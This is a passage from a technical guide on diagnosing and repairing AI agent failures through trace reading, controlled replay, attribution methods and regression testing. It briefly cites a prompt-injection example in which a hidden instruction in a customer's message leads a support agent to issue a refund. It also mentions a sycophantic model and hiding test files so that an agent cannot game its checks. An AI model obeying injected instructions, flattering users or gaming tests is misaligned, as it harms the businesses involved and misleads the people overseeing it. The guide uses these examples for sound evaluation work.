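Even so, earlier scores need a new baseline. Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the accuracy of the best position rule from a method's accuracy. On the hand-crafted runs, the original 8.8% is worse than always naming the last step. On the algorithm-generated runs, always naming the first step scores 16%, and the published scores they cite range from 12.5% to 51.6%. Some methods therefore do no better than that rule, while the best beats it by 35.6 percentage points.

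A low score can also mean that the model and the benchmark define the decisive step differently. On Llama 8B's airline runs, a Mistral model agreed with the labels 41% of the time. When the researchers told it that giving up counts as the decisive step, its agreement rose to 85%.

### Replaying the run

Reading a trace produces a suspect, and replay can test it. The method is a substitution test on one step:

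1. Restore the agent's history and its environment to their state just before step t. One way is to repeat every recorded action from the start and check each result against the trace.
2. Take the original action again, let the agent continue live to the end, and record whether it succeeds. Repeat this several times.
3. Restore the same state, take a corrected action instead, and let the same agent continue. Repeat this as often as with the original action.
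4. Compare the two success rates.

The runs with the original action are the control. Agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by chance, and without a control, an evaluator would attribute those successes to the correction.

In the leave example, the tester restores the state from just before step 3. The original action opens last year's policy, and the corrected action opens the current one. Suppose the agent succeeds in 15 of 20 runs with the corrected action and in 3 of 20 with the original, because it occasionally notices the date and looks for a newer policy.

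effect = 15/20 − 3/20 = 0.60

standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 / 20 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) = 0.125

95% interval = 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.125, or about 0.35 to 0.85

This simple formula is rough for so few runs. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives 0.30 to 0.77. Either way, opening the wrong policy clearly mattered. With five runs of each kind, 1 success in one group and 4 in the other would also give an effect of 0.60, but the interval would run from about 0 to 0.83, so the difference could be due to chance.

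The 5 failures in the corrected runs are also worth examining, because the agent must have gone wrong somewhere else. A tester who tries ten steps and reports the largest effect will probably overstate it, because chance partly determines which step shows the largest effect. New runs at that step give a fairer estimate.

The correction also mustn't give away the answer. If the tester replaced step 3 with the note "book the last week of March", the run would probably succeed even if step 3 hadn't caused the original failure.

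### Measuring the chance of success at every step

A tester can also restart the agent from many points in a failed run without correcting anything. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They define V(hₜ) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history after step t. The loss at step t is then

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

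On a failed run, these losses add up to the chance of success the agent had at the start. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss.

Across 47 failed runs of a Qwen3.6-27B agent on SWE-bench Verified, each restarted an average of 331 times, the largest drop in the agent's chance of success typically came 28% of the way through, often before it had edited anything. The decisive action was reading something in 81% of cases and an edit in only 6%. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before that step and in none of the 32 from just after it.

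Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to read the traces and name the first mistake. The models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The researchers checked 95 of the steps the models named, and the agent's estimated chance of success didn't fall at 64 of them. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

These results make the models look worse than they are, for two reasons. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent lost its chance of success gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. When the researchers simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. The estimates at the named steps are also noisy, because many are based on 16 restarts on each side. With that many restarts and a chance of success around 40%, more than a quarter of real 10-point drops will show up as no drop.

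The models' answers still weren't much use for deciding when to restart. In a calculation based on the measured curves, restarting the task from scratch at the best measured moment raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting it at the step a model named lowered expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points.

### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step without requiring a good correction, which takes work to find. It keeps every action before step k as recorded, then has the same model generate a new action at step k and continue the run to the end. Repeating this shows how often a new action at that step would have changed the outcome.

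In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call causes the damage, but the agent made the decision to refund in the previous step.

Resampling the order lookup also resamples every later step, including the decision to refund, so the lookup can seem to matter when it doesn't. Shah's rule is to take the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Resampling the lookup or the decision can prevent the refund, but resampling the confirmation comes too late, so the decision is the latest step that qualifies.

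The step the rule picks can change with the number of reruns. If an agent recovers from a late step 5% of the time, 20 reruns may show no effect, but several hundred probably will, and the rule will then pick that late step instead. It is therefore useful to look at the effect sizes as well as the step the rule picks.

Naming one step is also misleading when two steps caused the failure together. Shah built an artificial three-step agent that fails only if its first two steps both go wrong. Each of those two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when sampled again.

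| What the tester redraws | Failure rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | – |
| Step 1 and everything after it | 30% × 30% = 9% | 0.91 |
| Step 2 and everything after it | 30% | 0.70 |
| Step 3 | 100% | 0 |

The effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing the whole run lowers the failure rate by only 0.91. The rule would select step 2 and miss step 1, which is equally responsible.

For such cases, the tool estimates each step's Shapley value. It puts the steps in a random order and fixes them at their recorded actions one at a time, redrawing all the others. The tool records how much each newly fixed step raises the failure rate, then averages over many orders. For step 1, the exact value is

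½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

Step 2 has the same value, and step 3 has a value of zero. Shah's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a total of 0.909, compared with the exact total of 0.91.

The method therefore works on agents with a planted cause. Shah tested its accuracy only on artificial models like this one, so we don't yet know how well it works on real agents, which have dozens of steps and noisy outcomes.

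### ReplayRCA: can a model name a repair that works?

Canale and Soulis use replay to score the models that diagnose failures. Their agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated back office for an online shop. The simulation can restore any earlier state and checks that every replayed action gives exactly the recorded result.

The benchmark has 62 failures that small agents made repeatedly. A diagnosing model reads the whole failed run, which has 66 steps on average, then names one step and one replacement action. Its score is the success rate over five continuations from that step with the replacement action, minus the success rate over five with the original action.

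Grok 4.7 did best of 13 models, with a gain of 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32.3. The ranking means little because none of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku improved by 15.2 points at that setting. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 failures.

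In the control, the agent restarted from a randomly chosen step with its original action and still succeeded 27.7% of the time. A test that counted only successes after the replacement would have attributed all of those successes to the diagnosis.

In one 44-step run, the agent issued refunds for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed quite different repairs:

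| Step | Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A better email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 43 | A better email (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a particular order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Change a refund from 2.66 to 12.26 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

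A label that listed only step 43 would count the order lookup at step 34 as wrong, although that lookup may have worked too. The changed refund did harm, which makes sense because the email was the only thing wrong with the original run.

Always choosing the last step is a poor strategy here. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol do so, its gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Agreement with other models is also a weak guide. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth at repairing runs.

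These results are much more encouraging than those of Shen and colleagues, probably mostly because the tasks differ. In the back-office tasks, a single overlooked fact often changes the right action, and any repair that works earns credit, even if it comes long after the original mistake. The coding agents often went wrong gradually, and the models had to find one particular point. So a model that reads traces may be good at suggesting a repair to test but unreliable at finding where the run first went wrong. Its individual answers can also change when the question is repeated. When GPT-6 Luna was asked a second time about the same 62 failures, it chose the same step in 74% of them.

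### Hidden state and randomness

Replay is reliable only if the state is fully restored. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show how easily part of the state can be lost. They saved 24 states from a test environment whose tools fail at random, restored five copies of each, and continued each copy with a fixed script in place of a model.

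The saved states had identical digital fingerprints, and the five copies always behaved alike. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the random number sequence, so the copies had different tool failures from the original. Once the researchers saved that position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

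At least one restored copy therefore has to be compared with the original run, not just with other restored copies. That comparison has to cover more than the final grade, which was the same in every case and would have hidden the problem.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, looked for similar gaps in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs of an old GPT-4o agent without calling a model. The table shows how many runs they could confirm as matching.

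| What had to match | With the declared settings | With the random generator reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Test verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most mismatches under the strictest check were in messages about when a login would expire, and the database still ended up the same. These mismatches may not matter to someone studying the final state, but a live agent reads those messages and might act on them.

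In four runs, the output and verdict matched but the phone data differed, including password-reset codes. Restored copies of a run could differ even when the run passed every check. Liu and Lu restored one such run in two ways, logged out, and then tried to add a playlist using a login token from earlier in the run. The app accepted the request in one copy but refused it in the other, where logging out had cancelled the token. An agent continuing from those two states could succeed in one and fail in the other while making the same decisions.

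The model's output also varies from run to run, even at temperature 0, so a tester using a provider's hosted model usually has to compare success rates over many runs.

### Outside services and changed records

Outside a simulation, the data and systems an agent used can change after the failed run, which makes replaying it difficult for most companies. If HR has since withdrawn last year's leave policy and the trace holds no copy, the staff assistant can't open it again, and the control no longer repeats the mistake. Real tools also have lasting effects, so forty replays against the live payroll system could create forty bookings.

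A staging copy with restorable data solves much of this. If the company can't copy a service, the tester can record its replies and play them back, but a corrected agent may make a request that the original never made, and the recording will have no reply to it. Shah doesn't cover real tools with side effects. Shen and colleagues ran their agents without network access and could still rebuild only 74% of the runs they tried. The rest failed because they printed values that change every time.

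The agent's history and the state of the world also have to match. Suppose the tester restarts the leave run after step 10 and edits the history so that the agent appears to have read the current policy. The wrong booking is still in payroll, so the agent faces a booking that doesn't follow from its edited history. For measuring a mistake's total effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before the mistake or changing the history and the state together.

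### What to report

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Such a claim should be backed by actual runs from a restored state, with only the suspected cause changed, and by a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between the restored runs and the original. A claim about one exact path requires exact agreement under the same random numbers. A claim about success rates requires only that the restored and original runs' success rates differ by no more than a margin set in advance.

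They found no such certificate in the replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro. The experiments in their position paper don't apply the full standard. ReplayRCA, which they don't discuss, comes close because it checks every replayed result against the record.

A useful report on the leave run would say: "Opening last year's policy at step 3 lowered the success rate by 60 points (95% interval 30 to 77), based on 20 restarts with each action. Steps 1 and 2 gave the recorded results in every restart. We used a staging copy with the documents and payroll data of 12 February. Correcting step 6 also worked, in 14 of 20 restarts." The step 6 result matters because that step may be easier to fix, for example with a rule in the code that checks the expiry date before choosing a week.

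That report requires 60 agent runs for two steps, while a full curve like those of Shen and colleagues takes several hundred. For most failures, it makes sense to have a person and a model each suggest a step or two from the trace, then replay only those. If none of the corrections helps, the agent's chance of success may have fallen gradually, and restarting from every fifth or tenth step will show roughly where. A mistake that happened once and did little damage may not be worth replaying.

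## Confirming a repair and catching later regressions

Suppose the trace shows that the assembly code cut the leave policy off before the 3-month rule, and a developer raises the length limit. The employee's question now gets the right answer. That could be luck, and the longer passages could be pushing something else out of the context. To confirm the repair, the team:

1. changes only the length limit, so that any lasting difference comes from it;
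2. reruns the failed question several times with the old code and several times with the new, and checks that the 3-month rule now reaches the context;
3. reruns the tests for context assembly, including other long policies and long conversations;
4. reruns the tests for the whole assistant;
5. adds the failed question to the permanent tests.

### Why a passing rerun can mislead

A failed case often passes on the next attempt without any repair. In one set of mathematics runs, *MASIF* restarted the failed ones with the original step unchanged, and 42.1% succeeded. Repairing the step brought no clear further benefit in those runs. Step 2 therefore includes the old code as a control, as Canale and Soulis did with the original action in their replay tests.

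The share of failed tasks that succeed when simply rerun varies widely. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of web tasks from three multi-agent frameworks. When they restarted each task up to three times without changing anything, 6.90% succeeded. The rate was 4.29% when they first asked the agents to reflect on their failed answer, and 3.73% when they added a separate critic. Without the plain restarts for comparison, both methods would have looked like modest repairs.

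In one of the lucky successes, the agents were asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. They never found the weather records, but on a plain rerun they answered 30% from general knowledge, and the grader accepted it even though nothing had been fixed. Checking the context as well as the answer guards against mistaking such a success for a repair.

Successful runs can also fail when repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 39 failed at least once. Comparing one run before a repair with one after it is therefore weak evidence of whether the repair worked.

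Targeted repairs at a suspicious step fixed 20.15% of the failures in a single attempt, compared with 3.73% for interventions at a random step. The random interventions also lacked the targeted ones' specific advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right step.

### Testing the repair with the model that will use it

A stronger model makes fewer unrelated mistakes when used to test repairs, but the repairs chosen this way may help the original agent less. Liao and Liang measured this effect using 60 failed runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent in a simulated household. They prepared several possible repairs for each run, chose the best-looking one using test runs from different models, and measured how much it helped the original agent.

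| How they chose the repair | Average rise in the 7B agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Five test runs per repair by the 7B agent | 82 points |
| One test run per repair by the 7B agent | 63 points |
| One run per repair by the 7B agent at temperature 0 | 69 points |
| Twenty test runs per repair by a 14B Qwen model | 63 points |

Twenty runs of the larger 14B model were about as useful as one run of the 7B agent itself. More runs couldn't fully close the gap because the models sometimes need different repairs. In 37 cases where the two had preferred different repairs, each gained more from its own choice in new runs, the 7B agent by 33 points and the 14B model by 18.

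A newer version of the same agent was an even worse guide. After one round of further training, the new version's choices helped the old version by 55 to 60 points less than the old version's own choices did. The new version no longer needed a repair at 73% to 82% of the steps where the old version had needed one. So when a company changes its model, it should test whether each workaround still helps.

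Most teams can expect smaller gains, because the candidate repairs here included the correct next move, computed from information the agent couldn't see. The agents were also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In a simulated shop, choosing repairs with the 14B model lowered the reward by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a customer-service benchmark where choosing carefully did little better than choosing at random, using the wrong model lowered the score by 3 points. The remedy needs few runs in any case, since three per repair by the household agent did almost as well as five.

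### Turning the failure into a permanent test

Faults can return after they have been fixed. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed a later batch of conversations with their ordering agent, they found 14 new failure patterns, several of which were regressions of earlier fixes. Coding agents, which now write many repairs, also tend to cause regressions. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through chains of change requests to the same software. For every model, the most common first failure was breaking something that had worked. Most of the broken tests covered features that the agent itself had added for an earlier request.

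Rerunning a live agent is an unreliable regression test for an incident, because the new run may never reach the dangerous step. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records the inputs and outputs of every model call, tool call and routing decision. The test later replays the recorded outputs for the steps leading up to the fault, then runs the new code from there.

In one of their examples, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 of shares, but the model passes the amount to the trading tool as a number of shares. The old tool sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, while the repaired tool has a limit and blocks the order. The test replays the model's bad request and runs the tool live, so it fails with the old tool and passes with the new one. Every permanent test should meet that condition before anyone relies on it. A test that also replays the tool's output can't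 meet it, because the recording contains the bad sale regardless of which version of the tool is being tested.

This worked for all six incidents that Chawla and Koul built, and the whole set ran in 3.6 milliseconds. But the incidents were short and used simulated models, and each recording covers only one input. The researchers made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51. Another 110 changes made no difference for the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 altered details such as a status label, but the tools still blocked the bad action.

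The team therefore needs other tests alongside the permanent one. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined repairs that language models made to code after a software library had changed. Tests on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, taken from the library's release notes, cut this to 6.5% and rejected only 1% of correct repairs. For the leave question, the team might add a policy just over the new length limit and one whose last sentence reverses its first.

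Repairs that fail these tests are worth recording too. A system in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) accepts a repair only if it reduces the target fault on separate cases and keeps new failures within a limit. It records why each rejected repair failed so that nobody tries it again.

### Breaking one part at a time

A team that looks only at the total can miss a regression, even with a thorough set of tests. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on the ordering agent whose release gate had reported no failures. They sorted 238 cases, all of which passed at the start, into 23 groups. Most groups cover one part of the agent, such as the safety checks or the code that splits a request into smaller goals.

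The tests never call a language model. They check only the code around it, which always gives the same output for the same input. The 225 cases that test individual parts run in 2.39 seconds, while a single live conversation with the agent typically takes 73 seconds. (The other 13 cases test the agent from end to end and run separately.)

The researchers then broke seven parts, one at a time, and ran the tests again.

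| Part and fault | Cases in its group | Fall in its group (points) | Fall in the total (points) | Groups affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for out-of-scope requests rejects nothing | 11 | 36.4 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Signals of the customer's intent disappear | 20 | 25.0 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Escalation never happens | 16 | 50.0 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Defence scan allows everything | 19 | 63.2 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Rewriting step leaves the text unchanged | 15 | 80.0 | 5.9 | 3 |
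| Requests no longer split into goals | 11 | 90.9 | 5.9 | 2 |
| Matching of words to menu items finds nothing | 21 | 95.2 | 26.5 | 9 |

In six of the seven trials, the total fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points while the broken part's group fell by 25 to 91. The arithmetic is simple. When the out-of-scope filter stopped working, 4 of its 11 cases failed:

fall in the group = 4 / 11 = 36.4 points

fall in the total = 4 / 238 = 1.7 points

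A larger test set makes this worse. With 1,000 cases in total, the same four failures would lower the score by 0.4 points.

These tests have no noise, so if the score was 100% yesterday and is 98.3% today, something has changed. Zhang and colleagues argue that a drop of this size could pass for noise, which is true of tests with a live model, where scores vary by several points between runs. In this suite, the main benefit of the groups is that they show where to look. Masking is a greater danger for live tests, but the experiment didn't measure how the seven faults affected them.

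The group for the broken part had the largest fall in five of the seven trials and the second largest in the other two. In those two, the broken part was an early one that feeds later parts. When the agent could no longer match words to menu items, nine groups fell, and all six cases in the allergen group failed because the allergen check had no items to look up. A tester who started with the worst group would have examined the allergen code, which was working. When many groups fall together, it makes sense to begin with the earliest part that they all depend on.

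The researchers repeated the trials on a second version of the agent, built around Starbucks Singapore's menu. The score for the broken part's group fell by 50 to 100 points each time, and in six of the seven trials no other group's score changed. The exception was again the menu-matching fault, which affected other groups too. This shows that the groups can locate faults with more than one menu, but it provides little evidence about masking, because the second set had only 16 cases and its total score fell by 6 to 38 points.

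The results follow partly from the experiment's design. The researchers chose the faults and wrote each group of tests to check exactly the part they later broke, so they could expect that group's score to fall. The steady scores of most other groups are more informative. The tests can't detect a fault in the model. They also compare the agent with its own earlier behaviour, so if the agent was adding up bills incorrectly when the team saved the baseline, a correct repair would fail the test.

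### Parts that have no tests

Four of the 23 test groups were empty, including those for routing and memory. The software reports an empty group as untested instead of giving it 100%. Otherwise a report could show a perfect score for a part that nobody had tested, and deleting a difficult group would appear to improve the agent.

A real failure occurred in one of these gaps. The agent had sometimes placed orders that the customer hadn't confirmed, so the developers tightened the rule, but they tightened it too much. The agent then failed to place an order after an explicit "confirm" in about half of the conversations from that period. Human reviewers found the problem. The rule belonged to the routing group, which had no test cases. The report listed routing as untested, but that helps only if someone then writes the tests.

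The reviewers' finding also shows why a repair needs tests in both directions. One case should check that the agent doesn't order without confirmation, and another that it orders once the user confirms. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app. The team needed both questions that require a search and questions the model should answer from memory, because testing only the first kind could produce a model that searches for almost everything.

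A group that has tests can also miss a fault. Zhang and colleagues restored two bugs from the agent's history, and no group's score changed. One bug made the out-of-scope filter reject reasonable questions about what the agent could do, but all 11 of the filter's cases still passed. The researchers explain that the suite gives no information about behaviour it doesn't test, but a developer would have seen 100% next to the filter's name. A useful report would list the behaviours each group covers as well as the number of cases.

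### What to run, and when

No team can afford to run every test after every change, so the cheap ones run most often.

| When | What runs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every change to code, prompts, settings or documents | Checks without a model, and recorded incidents | Faults in routing, context assembly, filters and tools |
| Before a release | Repeated live runs of the whole system | Changes in the model's behaviour, and parts that clash |
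| During a gradual release | The new version, on a small share of real requests | Problems with questions that nobody thought to test |
| All the time after release | Questions with known answers, sent the way users send them | Provider changes, failed index updates and faulty servers |

In the first row, **every change** has to include changes to prompts and settings as well as code. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, a course page, gives an invented example from an insurer. A developer shortens the instructions for a coding agent and deletes a rule against logging full responses. The rule looks redundant because another check already keeps labelled personal data out of the logs, but without it the agent logs an unlabelled note containing a customer's name and phone number. A test from an earlier task fails and blocks the change. Because this suite calls the live model, the page recommends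 running it every night and whenever the agent's configuration changes, with 20 to 50 real tasks.

Testing with live runs before a release is expensive because each case must be repeated. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in one scenario's pass rate takes about 100 runs. Fifty scenarios would need 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 a run. This assumes the team already knows the old pass rate. If neither version has been measured and their true pass rates are 90% and 80%, each version would need more than 200 runs per scenario.

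A team can save money by no longer repeating a scenario once the result is clear, which cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. It can also pool related scenarios, though a pooled score can hide a fault in one of them. When there are too few runs to decide, Bhardwaj recommends reporting "inconclusive" instead of a pass. For a rule that protects people's records or money, an inconclusive result is probably a reason to delay the release.

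**Gradual release.** *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes three ways of trying a new version on real requests. In a shadow deployment, the new version answers the requests, but users see only the old version's answers. A canary release sends a small share of users to the new version. An A/B test compares the two versions' effects on business outcomes. An agent in a shadow deployment must not have access to the real tools, or it might repeat the old version's actions, such as booking an employee's leave.

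Commey suggests sending 5–10% of requests to a new prompt, watching the results for 24 to 48 hours and switching back if quality drops. This can catch problems that a prepared test set misses. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) warns that a repair may do well on a fixed set of documents but badly on unusual real ones.

However, two days may be too short for a small service. If an assistant gets 10,000 requests a day and 5% go to the new version, the team has 1,000 answers after 48 hours. If it grades them all, it can detect a fall from 90% to about 87%, but not to 89%. Collecting enough user ratings takes even longer because few people leave them, and users can rate bad answers highly, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

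Switching back also has to restore everything that changed together. If the new version came with a new embedding model, returning to the old software without the old index would recreate the mismatch that ruined one company's search for nine days.

A system can get worse after release even when its owner has changed nothing. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that new tools and new user behaviour can undermine a version that passed on an earlier workload. Microsoft's guidance recommends scheduled tests on the live system with synthetic data, and distinguishes them from monitoring, which tracks the system's general health. For the staff assistant, a scheduled test could ask 20 policy questions every hour as an invented employee. These questions should go through the same public address, router and servers as everyone else's, so that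 the test can catch faults in any of them. Anthropic decided to test its production systems for this reason after its serving faults in 2025.

### A front desk in three languages

*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) proposes a procedure for turning a deployed system's failures into tests. The system is a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. It speaks Mandarin, Cantonese and English, and visitors may take its answers as the institution's official position.

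The procedure has four steps. A reviewer marks the failure and records the question, language, prompt version and score. A developer makes the smallest change that should fix it. The team then tests the original question, similar questions on the same topic, and the versions in the other two languages. It closes the case only after three consecutive rounds in which neither the original failure nor a new failure from the same source appears.

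Including the similar questions makes passing all three rounds much stronger evidence that the repair worked. If a faulty answer still appears one time in five, the original question alone has a 51% chance of passing all three rounds. If eight similar questions share the fault and fail independently at the same rate, the chance that all nine pass every round is about 0.2%.

Meng hasn't yet tested whether the procedure reduces failures. The pilot covers only the search for candidates, and it used 27 prepared questions in each language, not visitors' questions. The 81 answers averaged 23.15 out of 24, but scores differed between languages for 14 of the 27 questions. In the worst case, the English answer scored 24 and the Cantonese one 15. The average didn't show these differences, just as the ordering agent's total didn't show a broken filter.

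Nine of the 14 differences were only one or two points, which could come from inconsistency in the automatic grader. The grader also gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency across languages, although it was shown only one language at a time, and it rated the three lowest-scoring answers "excellent". Comparing the answers in different languages side by side would be a better test.

### Tests that go stale

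Tests become less useful as the system and its surroundings change. Anthropic separates capability tests, which contain tasks that are still hard for the system, from regression tests, which it should pass nearly every time. Once the system masters a hard task, the task can move to the regression set, where it can still detect failures but can no longer show improvement. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its own short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

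Other tests become wrong when the rule behind them changes, so each test needs an owner and a link to the document that contains the rule. Recorded incidents need upkeep too. Chronicle raises an error when the agent calls a recorded part more or fewer times than before, so the team knows to make a new recording. But it doesn't detect when the same calls happen in a different order.

A team can also accidentally tune a system to its tests. If developers try 20 prompts on the same 100 cases, and each prompt has an 80% chance of passing any case, the best one will score about 87% by luck and probably fall back to about 80% on new cases. Microsoft recommends separate data for tuning and for the final test. The team should keep the final cases away from whoever writes the prompts, including any coding agent, and replace them after using the results to make several decisions. In Anthropic's course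 example, the software deletes the test files from the agent's working copy before each run so the agent can't find the checks it has to pass.

Deliberately breaking part of the system is a good way to check whether an old set of tests still works. Once a quarter, someone could switch off the permission check in the staging copy, put last year's leave policy back in the index, or cut every passage in half. If the tests still pass, they have missed the fault and need repairing before any further work on the assistant.
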